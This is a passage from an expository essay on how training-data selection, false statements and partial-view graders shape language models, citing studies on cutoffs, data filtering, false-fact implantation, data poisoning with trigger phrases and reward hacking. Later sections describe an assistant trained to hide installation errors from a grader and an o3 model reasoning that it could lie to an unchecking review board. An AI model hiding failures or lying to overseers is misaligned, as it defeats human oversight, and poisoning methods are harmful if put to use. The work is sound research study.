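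A corpus also underrepresents the years just before its cutoff, because people go on writing about events long after they happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay between an event and text about it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten years. A corpus that ends 13 years after an event would then contain 1 − e^(−1.3), or 73%, of everything that people will ever write about it. For an event three years before the end, the share would be only 26%. This may be why the surprisal of vintage models starts to rise for events shortly before their cutoffs.

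Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, studied this delay in a model trained on classical Chinese texts written before 1840. Many of the texts were undated, and a first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Liu then rebuilt the collection, using a language model to classify most of the books by date. The coverage of the model trained on the new collection still ended nearer 1820 than 1840, because officials compiled the chronicle of each reign after the emperor's death and did not finish the one for 1821 to 1850 until 1856.

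To test this explanation, Liu trained two smaller models, one on the text up to 1840 and the other on the same text plus later court records and books, which added only 2.7% more text. For every decade up to the 1810s, the two models' surprise at historical events differed by no more than 2%. From the 1820s, surprise was 7% higher in the model without the later records, and from the 1840s it was 10 to 20% higher. How well that model predicted events from a given period therefore depended on the available records, not on the cutoff Liu had chosen.

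### Selection by quality

Developers of modern language models also select text by quality, usually with automatic rules or a trained classifier. These rules can have surprising effects. Kocur dropped lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic, to remove badly scanned text. The rule removed about a tenth of the lines, but those lines contained 52% of the digits, so the models saw fewer price lists and tables. It also removed many of the dates that Kocur later used to look for modern material.

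Another of his rules required common Polish words to make up at least 3% of a text. A 5% limit would have removed 373 files, including an encyclopedia he considered the densest available source of what a Pole of that century knew. Requiring accurate OCR probably favours cleanly printed books with simple layouts over crowded newspaper pages. Liu excluded 825 books that could not be dated, which made poorly documented kinds of writing less likely to be included.

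Developers often filter web text with a classifier trained to recognize pages that resemble a reference set, such as Wikipedia and published books. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and applied it to American high-school newspapers. The filter favoured papers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match other reasonable measures of quality, such as factual accuracy.

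A filter of this kind uses similarity to its reference set as a measure of quality, much as the hospital algorithm used cost as a measure of need. Without any filter, though, much of the training data would be advertising and garbled text. Developers have to choose some standard, and they can at least check whose writing it removes.

### Removing a subject

Developers can also remove a subject on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text that might help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. These models performed much worse on the dangerous subject than models trained on unfiltered text, but about as well on unrelated tasks.

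The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on relevant text. This was much less effective on the filtered models than on models that had learned the material and then received safety training, which suggests that safety training tends to hide knowledge without erasing it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

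It is uncertain whether filtering would work as well for much larger models. A more capable model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology, as the vintage models worked out a little programming from a few examples. Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. This hardly matters when a vintage model is trained on a few sentences about 1918, but it might matter when the missed text is a few pages of dangerous instructions.

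### Missing and denied facts

A fact can be absent from a model in two ways. It is *missing* if the model has no particular answer to the question, and *denied* if the model favours an answer that contradicts it. The surprise measure can be the same for both. Suppose a model whose training text ends in 1930 is asked who won the 1932 US presidential election. If it assigns equal probability to 100 politicians, Roosevelt gets 1%. If it assigns 99% to Herbert Hoover, Roosevelt might also get 1%. The log loss on the right answer is then about 4.6 in both cases, even though Roosevelt's win is missing in the first and denied in the second.

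To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what the model outputs instead of the truth. Chronologic includes 62 questions that ask for information nobody had at the time. The right response is to express uncertainty or decline to answer, so a confident answer counts as a mistake.

Removing text from the training data usually leaves facts missing, but the remaining text can also contradict those facts. For example, a collection that ends in 1900 contains confident claims that heavy flying machines could never work, so a model trained on it may reproduce the claim that aeroplanes are impossible. Penicillin would be missing from the collection but not denied, since nobody in 1900 was arguing against it.

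Whether a model lacks a fact or has learned the opposite affects how easy it is to correct. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use knowledge missing from their training data once it appeared in the prompt. A model that has learned the opposite may instead treat the prompt as a mistake or a story.

### When the training period passes for the present

A model can also treat current events as false when they are missing from its training data. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model kept answering that it was still 2024 and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. It accepted the real date after a web search. The problem predated Gemini 3. In a forum post titled *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported that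 the previous version had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty computer clock.

Selection offers a possible explanation. Suppose a model's training text ends in December 2024. No genuine news report from 2026 can be in it, so any text there that carries a 2026 date must be fiction, a forecast or an error. In the notation used earlier,

p(genuine | dated 2026, S=1) = 0.

A model that learned this pattern perfectly would classify every news story from 2026 as invented, as those in its training data were, even when users show it real ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on Gemini, but the mistakes users describe fit it well. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model, while editing a newsletter about recent events, treated the text as fiction set in 2025.

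The confusion does not always spoil the answer. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user describes asking Gemini 3 Pro about current affairs in February 2026. Summaries of the model's reasoning described real search results as satire or a simulation, and sometimes suggested that the question was a test (a suspicion covered in a later section). The final answers were nearly always reasonable, but the model put a lot of effort into reaching them.

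A more systematic study suggests that a model can encode more than one current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs, such as "was", with those of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the year implied by the model's grammar. Across 13 models without instruction training, that year differed from the end of the training data by an average of only ten months.

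A model's implied year closely follows its training text. OLMo 2, a model with public training data, was trained on two collections of text, one after the other. Its implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in a small version and from 2022 to 2024 in a larger one. Counting the same phrases in the collections, without using a language model, gave 2020 for the first and 2024 for the second.

A model's answer to the question of what year it is comes mostly from later training on instructions. Before that stage, OLMo 2's answer varied with the wording of the question, but afterwards it was consistently 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the instruction data, the answer became 2223, but the model's verb tenses still implied 2022. Fine-tuning sometimes shifts a model's assumed period more broadly, as with the old bird names in the next section.

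Developers often put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Van Adrichem's team tested this with 351 years. A small version of OLMo 2, trained to expect a date there, stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Of the newer models tested, the largest Qwen 3.5 always stated the right year, and its verbs matched that year 53% of the time. The largest Gemma 3 stated the right year only 30% of the time.

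Choosing between "is" and "was" is a narrow test, and a model that gets it wrong may still reason correctly from a date in its prompt. The models tested were open and had at most 27 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems may do better. But a developer who checks only whether a model can state today's date could miss other behaviour that still depends on the year its training data ended.

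## False statements in training data

False statements in training data can mislead a model as much as missing text can. Any large training set contains some, often alongside true statements about the same thing. Log loss treats true and false statements alike, because it measures only how well a model predicts the text.

### Four things a model might follow

Suppose a training set contains 100 answers to the same question, 30 of them right and 70 wrong in the same way. The best predictor, p(y | x, S=1), gives the wrong answer a probability of 70%. If a model can store every answer, training rewards it for matching how often each answer appears in the set.

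A model can't store everything in its training data, and it also has to answer questions that the data don't contain. A rule that covers many cases helps with both problems, so a model might favour answers with *internal consistency*, meaning answers that follow from one rule or fit one picture of the world. This would often favour the truth, because people who get a sum right all get the same answer, while wrong answers often differ. But it could also favour a false theory if that theory is consistent.

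The *apparent reliability of the source* matters if something in the text reveals who wrote it. If the 30 right answers came from encyclopedias and the 70 wrong ones from a forum, a model that can tell the two sources apart could predict every answer, reducing its average log loss on them from 0.61 to zero. It would then give the right answer when continuing an encyclopedia article and the wrong one when continuing a forum thread.

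The training loss doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so a model can favour true statements only through other properties they tend to have, such as being common, agreeing with one another or coming from careful writers. These properties usually occur together in ordinary text, which makes it hard to tell which of them a model follows. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites one earlier study that points to frequency and another that points to a bias towards sources that look trustworthy.

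### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tried to separate consistency from frequency. A program generated 5,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the training set twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, so neither had an advantage in frequency or format.

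Krestnikov trained small language models, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, from scratch on each of two versions of a training set that contained errors. In one version, the errors were random. For example, the right answer to "expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x" is 2x + 15, and a random slip in the last step might give 2x + 11. In the other version, all the errors in a given type of problem followed a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which would give 2x + 5.

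Researchers usually score such a model by giving it pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and counting how often it assigns the correct one a higher probability. With random errors, the largest model did so for 87.4% of problems.

That figure overstates what the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will appear. The problems in this test had an average of 12 possible wrong answers. The model would give the right answer a probability of 50% and divide the other 50% among the 12 wrong ones, or about 4% each. The right answer would then get a higher probability in every comparison, even though the model has only matched the frequencies in its data.

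Krestnikov's correction is to add up the probabilities of all the errors that the program could have produced:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)), summed over every possible error i.

The model in the example scores 50% on this measure no matter how many errors are possible. Any score above 50% means that a model gives the right answer more probability than its frequency justifies.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise score | Random errors: right answer's share | One false rule: right answer's share |
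|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gives the right answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors. That is 9 percentage points above an even split, rather than the 37 that the pairwise score implies.

A model that hasn't learned the arithmetic will score below 50% whether or not it favors wrong answers, so the smaller models' low shares don't show that they favor them. Krestnikov also trained models on a related set of problems with no wrong solutions. The smallest still put about 36% of the probability on errors that weren't in its training data, compared with 0.3% for the largest.

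When the false solutions followed one consistent rule, the right answer's share at 86 million parameters was 48.8%, so the preference for right answers had disappeared. The small shortfall from 50% seems to come from length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average and shorter texts tend to get more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was 49.3%.

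In a second training set, each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong answer, but not both. The largest model's results were almost the same, at 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a false rule. With this set, the preference for right answers appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters.

### When errors outnumber right answers

A model can give right answers more than their share of the training data, even when random errors are more common. In one test, each problem appeared once with a right solution and four times with random errors. A model that matched these frequencies would give the right answer a share of 20%, but the largest model gave it 36.1%.

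A consistent false rule has a very different effect. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false answer in 90%. The pairwise score is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer. The results show that the truth of the minority answer did little to stop the model from preferring the false one. They don't show that the model gave the majority answer more weight than its frequency justified, because a model that matched frequencies perfectly would have preferred the more common answer every time.

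Scattered errors also seem to do less practical harm than an equal number of errors that agree with one another, because chatbots often produce the most probable answer or something close to it. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and seven different wrong answers 10% each, its most probable answer is right, even though the wrong answers total 70%. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve new problems by always choosing the most probable next token, the one trained on random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained on a false rule got 35.5%.

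Krestnikov ran a similar experiment with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one version he swapped names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 46 to 49% of pairs. He also tried random swaps, but the result couldn't be scored fairly because nobody could list all the false paragraphs those swaps might produce.

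### Two failed tests of an explanation

Krestnikov based these experiments on the idea that training favours models that make the data more compressible. A model's log loss, measured in bits, is the length of the code needed to store the data using the model's predictions, so a lower loss means a shorter code. Right answers to mathematics problems all follow from a few rules, whereas a model has to store each random error separately. A single false rule takes up about as little space as a true one, which would explain why the right answer loses its advantage when the errors follow one.

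If this were the mechanism, the right answer should do better as the false system becomes more complicated. Krestnikov tested this in two ways.

In one experiment, the program picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. The pairwise score rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten, but the right answer's share did not rise. It was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The second rule had only split the probability of a wrong answer between two possibilities. An earlier version of the paper used this experiment as its main evidence, and Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim.

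The other experiment used one false rule and varied how much a model had to store to apply it. The rule added an offset from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries to the product of two numbers. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's share against the one wrong answer in the training data rose steadily from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew. Against every wrong answer the table could produce, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, in order of table size. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over the entries, so each wrong answer gets little of it. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the work rather than a demonstrated result.

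With the one-entry table, the right answer got more than half the probability at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest model to 55.6% in the largest. This was unexpected because a rule that always adds the same offset is as consistent as a false rule can be and allows only one wrong answer per problem. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but he notes that this rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct. Perhaps the model learns from the correct steps how numbers combine, which gives it some reason to expect a different product from the false one.

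Another of his results supports this. When he added steps that checked an answer against a different kind of problem, the smallest model's pairwise score against a false rule rose from about 47% to 71%. He didn't measure the share in that case, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a false rule may need to be consistent with the rest of the data, and not only with itself, for a model to accept it.

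### Errors that a model can predict

Random errors differ from a false rule in that they take many forms and nobody can predict which one will appear. To test predictability separately, Krestnikov kept the list of possible errors the same and changed how the program chose among them. Each wrong answer again added an offset from a table, this time with ten entries. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which entry to use, so a model could learn to predict the error. In harder versions, the entry depended on the sum of two or three last digits. For this test he trained larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, and scored them on new problems that each had about 17 possible wrong answers.

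| How the program chose the error | Right answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5 to 56.8% |
| By one digit | 43.1 to 44.7% |
| By two digits | 48.6 to 49.2% |
| By three digits | 47.6 to 48.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.3 to 50.7% |

The ranges cover different model sizes because Krestnikov tested the two-digit and three-digit versions only at 418 and 474 million parameters. The right answer did best against unpredictable errors and worst when one digit was enough to identify the error.

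The details don't support the conclusion that the models had come to believe the false system. In the 474-million-parameter model, the right answer held 43% of the probability overall, and about 65% when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected. This implies that roughly 24% went to the selected wrong answer and a third to other wrong answers, which a model that had adopted the false system would have no reason to favour. Some of the fall in the right answer's probability may reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic, but the saved results aren't enough to distinguish this from belief in the false system. The training sets also contained different problems, so one may have been harder to learn from than another.

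All of these results come from a single-author preprint, mostly about synthetic mathematics, and the models are tiny by commercial standards. The models' design also affects the results. A 413-million-parameter model of an older design gave the right answer only 51.2% of the time against random errors, compared with 56.8% for a newer design of nearly the same size, possibly because of a difference in inductive bias. Mathematics is also unusual because a few rules generate all the right answers. No rule generates politicians' birthdays, so a true birthday has much less of this kind of advantage over a false one.

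The contrast between scattered and consistent errors is the best-supported part of the work, since it appeared in two training sets and two model designs. It also suggests that adding sources of text, like adding sensors, helps mainly when their errors are independent.

### Planting a false fact

Training a model from the start on conflicting statements shows which ones it favours. Developers can also take a finished model, train it further on documents that all assert the same falsehood, and check how firmly it holds the claim. Slocum and colleagues did this with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. The method starts with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, for instance that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then plans and writes thousands of documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.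 The team trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They compared this with two methods that take fewer resources. One was to write 20 persuasive prompts asserting the claim and use the best of them. The other was to directly edit the parameters associated with a fact.

A model can repeat a claim without using it in other tasks, so Slocum and colleagues tested what they call *belief depth*. They gave the model tasks that the claim should affect indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the claim. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

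Prompted models and fine-tuned models both used the false claims in their work, but editing a model's parameters usually failed to make it do so. When challenged, the prompted models often gave the claims up, while the fine-tuned models usually kept them and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. In a separate test, Qwen 3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, rarely dropped a planted claim even when it reasoned for longer.

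How well this worked depended on how much the claim conflicted with other knowledge. The team planted 24 claims of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
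| Obvious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

False claims about events after the model's original training were the easiest to implant, because the model had not learned the true facts. Those results need some caution, because many of the false claims were that a surprising event had not happened, which the original model already treated as plausible. Training on obvious errors had fragile effects. The model that learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage stating it.

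The team also used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property, in this case truth, from a model's internal state. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified planted claims as true, except for the most obvious errors. They did the same for claims supplied in a prompt, even though the models abandoned those claims under pressure, so a probe's result is weak evidence of how firmly a model will hold a claim.

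A more demanding probe, trained on a smaller model with planted claims of both kinds, still separated most planted falsehoods from real knowledge. But it missed all of the false claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Its success on the rest doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

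Later work tried to get some of the same effect from prompts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents written as if whatever facts its prompt lists were true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the trained model abandoned false facts more easily under repeated objections than models that had each learned one false fact from 10,000 documents.

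These studies provide little evidence about which claims a model would adopt in ordinary training, because the planted documents all agreed with one another and came last in training. They show that a model can hold a false claim in much the same way as a true one if the claim doesn't conflict with too much else the model has learned. The results for gravity resemble the exception in Krestnikov's experiments, where other parts of the training data supported a different answer.

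### Old names for birds

Fine-tuning a model on documents can change more than the facts it learns from them. *Weird Generalization* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) describes an example. Training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century, according to the summary in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026).

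An outdated name, unlike a wrong sum, was correct when people used it, and it is evidence about the writer's period. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the text it is producing comes from the nineteenth century, and that each old name is 100 times as likely in text from that period as in modern text. If the names count as independent evidence, three of them raise the odds to 100 to 1. A model that has come to assume a nineteenth-century setting in this way will also answer questions about transport or medicine differently, even though the training documents mentioned neither.

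Fine-tuning doesn't follow this calculation exactly. The data also fit a modern writer who likes old bird names, and the names alone can't show which explanation is right, so the result depends on the model's inductive bias. Someone who checked each document for factual errors might miss the problem, because the harm comes from what the documents have in common.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

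People sometimes add text to the web to change the models that learn from it, which researchers call *data poisoning*. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training set. It had seemed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make poisoning harder as models and their training sets grew. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

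The main experiments tested a narrow behaviour, in which poisoned models produced gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. In smaller experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, or made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. None of these tests measured whether a model came to accept a false claim.

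That difference is important, and the formula for the best predictor suggests why. The trigger phrase appears only in poisoned documents, so

p(gibberish | trigger, S=1) = 1

however much clean text surrounds them. Clean text says nothing about what should follow the trigger, and so it doesn't compete with the poison. A false claim about a well-known subject has plenty of competition. If 250 documents say that Paris is in Belgium and 10,000 say that it is in France, the false ones make up 2.4% of the total. If the subject is a village that only five other documents mention, they make up 98%.

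We should therefore expect a fixed number of false documents to mislead a model about obscure subjects but not about famous ones. Krestnikov's results on frequency fit this, though his models were much smaller and his experiments did not involve an attacker. If Krestnikov's findings carry over to ordinary text, an attacker would also do better to repeat one consistent story than to spread many different ones.

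### Labelling text by source

Developers cannot delete every false statement from a training set, and a model needs some of them to recognize common mistakes. Developers can instead keep the text and label its source. In the example with 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones, the label "encyclopedia" or "forum" would let a model learn both sets of answers without mixing them. A developer could then put "encyclopedia" in front of a user's question.

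*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters trained on documents with the web address placed before each one. A final stage of training left the addresses out so that the models would also work without them. The method made training more efficient for every model size and all three collections of web text. Adding a suitable address to a prompt, even an invented one, could also steer a finished model's behaviour.

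In another test, the researchers replaced each address with a meaningless code. They concluded that the labels mainly group documents by source. That makes sense, because a model can learn which documents resemble one another without any information about the publisher's reputation.

Results from other studies are more mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with other kinds of label, including a score for educational value and a description of topic and format, and found that addresses made prediction errors fall faster during training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with known grammars and found that labels can make a model worse at some tasks. A model that always receives a label gets less practice at inferring the kind of document from its text, so it has more trouble inferring the missing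 context when a prompt is short and has no label.

These experiments measured how efficiently models learned, how well they did on later tasks and whether users could steer them. They don't show that labels make a model's answers more accurate when its sources disagree. The closest evidence is discouraging. Slocum and colleagues varied how credible their synthetic documents appeared, and report in an appendix that this made little difference to how firmly a model held the planted claim. But those documents all supported the same claim, so training didn't reward the model for learning which sources to discount.

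Source labels should help more when reliable and unreliable sources contradict each other on many questions. Even then, training rewards a model only for learning what each source tends to say. If encyclopedias are right 95% of the time and a forum 40% of the time, a model can learn to imitate both accurately, but the loss does not favor the encyclopedia's answer when a question has no label. Someone has to decide which label marks good answers, then either add it to the prompt or reward the model for answering in that style.

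That choice has risks. If the encyclopedias share a mistake, a model asked for an encyclopedia's answer will repeat it. Labels can also be wrong, as the library catalogues were for some of the vintage models. And if a label depends on reputation, an attacker has a reason to publish false claims on a trusted site, because the model would give them whatever weight it gives that site's address.

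## What graders and tests can see

A *grader* scores a system's output. It may be a person comparing two answers, a program that runs tests on code, or another model. An *evaluation input* is a case, observation or record shown to the grader. Like training data, evaluation inputs come from an observation process, and they can leave out the part of the world that matters.

Some evaluation inputs produce a reward during training. The training procedure adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely, so these inputs shape the system directly. Developers use other inputs only for testing. Test scores don't change the parameters, but they still affect which system people use, because developers keep the versions that score well.

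This indirect influence is weaker than that of training, because choosing one of 20 versions conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information from the test, whereas training may use millions of scores. But it can still make test scores misleading. If all 20 versions would solve 70% of problems of some kind in the long run, and their errors on a 500-problem test are independent, the best of them will score about 74%, with the extra four points due to luck. Developers may also turn failures they catch in use into new tests and then improve the system until it passes them, which makes testing more like training.

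### Testing on the same selection

The usual test holds back some of the collected cases. For a given model, let L₁ be its average loss on the kinds of case that enter the dataset (S=1) and L₀ its average loss on the rest. Its average loss on the whole target population is

P(S=1) × L₁ + P(S=0) × L₀.

Held-back cases all have S=1, so they can be used to estimate only L₁. Two populations with the same p(x, y | S=1) will give the same test results, apart from chance variation, even if their unrecorded cases differ completely. In the earlier admission example, a model that predicts condition B for everyone without condition A is right for 95% of held-back hospital patients, but for only 18% of the town.

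A large test set can also contain less information than its size suggests. Alampara and colleagues give the example of a model tested on 100 nearly identical crystals, with a correlation of 0.99 between them, and estimate that this is equivalent to around 14 independent tests. That estimate seems too high. If the model's errors on n crystals all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the usual formula for the equivalent number is n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), which gives about one when n is 100 and ρ is 0.99.

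A model's score also depends on how widely the test cases vary. ESOL, a collection of solubility measurements, covers a range of more than 13 powers of ten. A model with a typical error of one power of ten would have an R² of about 0.89 on compounds whose solubilities have a standard deviation of three powers of ten, but an R² of zero on compounds with a standard deviation of one. Chemists designing a drug usually need to compare compounds within a narrow range, and a high R² over a wide range is little evidence that the model can do that.

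### When hiding an error scores better

A grader may also have an incomplete view of each case. Let s be the state of the world after the system acts, and let o = O(s) be what the grader observes. The reward is some function R(o). If two actions lead to states s₁ and s₂ with O(s₁) = O(s₂), then

R(O(s₁)) = R(O(s₂)),

however different the two states are. Training then gives no reason to prefer the better state. This is the problem of the diamond in the vault, except that the system now chooses its actions partly for how they will look.

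In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when those people see only part of what the system does. In one example, an assistant installs software while the user reads only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so the user can't tell from a blank log whether it hid an error or never tried to install anything.

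The following numbers are invented. A working installation is worth 10 to the user. A failure with a visible error is worth −2, because the user has to deal with it, and a hidden failure is worth −6, because the user discovers it later. When the log is blank, the grader assigns a 10% chance to a hidden failure and a 90% chance to the assistant having done nothing, which is worth 0. The blank log therefore scores 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.

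| What happened | Log shows | True value | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Success | 10 | 10 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error | −2 | −2 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −6 | −0.6 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

If half of all attempts fail, an assistant that shows its errors averages 4 in both true value and score. One that hides them averages 2 in true value but 4.7 in score, so training favours hiding errors. Training favours showing them if the grader thinks more than a third of blank logs conceal a failure.

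Lang and colleagues prove a more general result with two quantities. The overestimate is the amount by which the grader's score exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimate is the reverse. On average, for any way of behaving,

score = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

The assistant that hides errors has a score of 4.7, which is its true value of 2 plus an overestimate of 2.7 minus an underestimate of 0. If the behaviour with the highest score has a lower true value than the behaviour with the highest true value, it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate or both. Lang and colleagues call the larger overestimate *deceptive inflation* and the smaller underestimate *overjustification*. An assistant shows overjustification if it fills the log with details the user doesn't want, because a suspicious grader would otherwise assume that it had done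 nothing.

These definitions don't require any intent to deceive. They depend on the grader not knowing how the system behaves. A grader who knew that the assistant always hid its failures would score a blank log at −6, and hiding would lose its advantage. In practice, graders have to work out how a system behaves while training is changing it.

Another remedy might be to model what the grader believes and correct for it. In four small simulated tests, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the grader's beliefs found it in three, though in one of those by luck, according to Lang and colleagues. In the fourth, the system still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the system can learn only an average value for the two cases from the feedback. If the grader thinks the cases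 are equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits the feedback as well as 0 without suppression and 20 with it. A system that learned the second pair of values would have a reason to suppress errors every time.

The theory assumes a very simple grader, but Lang and colleagues cite two sets of experiments from 2024 in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had a partial view or little time. More recent evidence comes from the reasoning some models write before they answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined a version of OpenAI's o3 model from before its safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model.

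In one test, the model had to send a review board a copy of answers it had already given in private. The model wrote that it could lie because the board apparently couldn't check the copy, and then that a hidden evaluation might compare the copy with the original answers. This shows that the model could produce reasoning about what a grader observes, but it is weaker evidence that this reasoning controlled its actions. During training, the model wrote about more and more kinds of oversight in this test, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

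### Benchmarks as instruments

A *benchmark* is a standard set of problems, with a rule for scoring the answers, that developers use to compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat benchmarks as measuring instruments. They borrow from psychologists the idea that validity belongs to a conclusion drawn from a score rather than to the test alone, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another. They list sufficient conditions for five kinds of conclusion, though weaker conditions may sometimes be enough.

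| Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Generalization: the model will do as well on new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation: it will do as well on related benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data, and the score is informative about other ways of scoring |
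| Conceptualization: it will do as well on the task in general | The problems capture the task, the data represent its categories, and the score reflects success |
| Predictability: no model could do much better | The models are varied enough, the data are plentiful enough, and the relevant facts were measured |
| Decision: people should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

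Construct validity, discussed earlier for labels, mostly concerns the third row. ImageNet shows how the answers can differ from row to row. When Recht's team rebuilt the test set, models did 11 to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The team attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the images, rather than to years of choosing models by their ImageNet scores, because the drop was smaller for newer and better models. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is better for ranking models than for predicting how often they will be wrong elsewhere.

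Its scoring rule is also odd, because a model could make five guesses per image and was marked right if any of them matched the label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as correct, while a list of two other schnauzers and an Irish terrier would count as wrong. About a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label. The choice of scoring rule can also change how models rank, as Alampara and colleagues found on their own chemistry benchmark.

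Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used survey data to predict how American teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. The scores may be low because of limits in the data rather than because lives are unpredictable. The survey had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, and later interviews found influences it had missed. For example, one girl whose grades were better than predicted had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data typically available will probably be poor.

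### An audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. It then has to change the code to pass a set of tests it isn't shown. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed many with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

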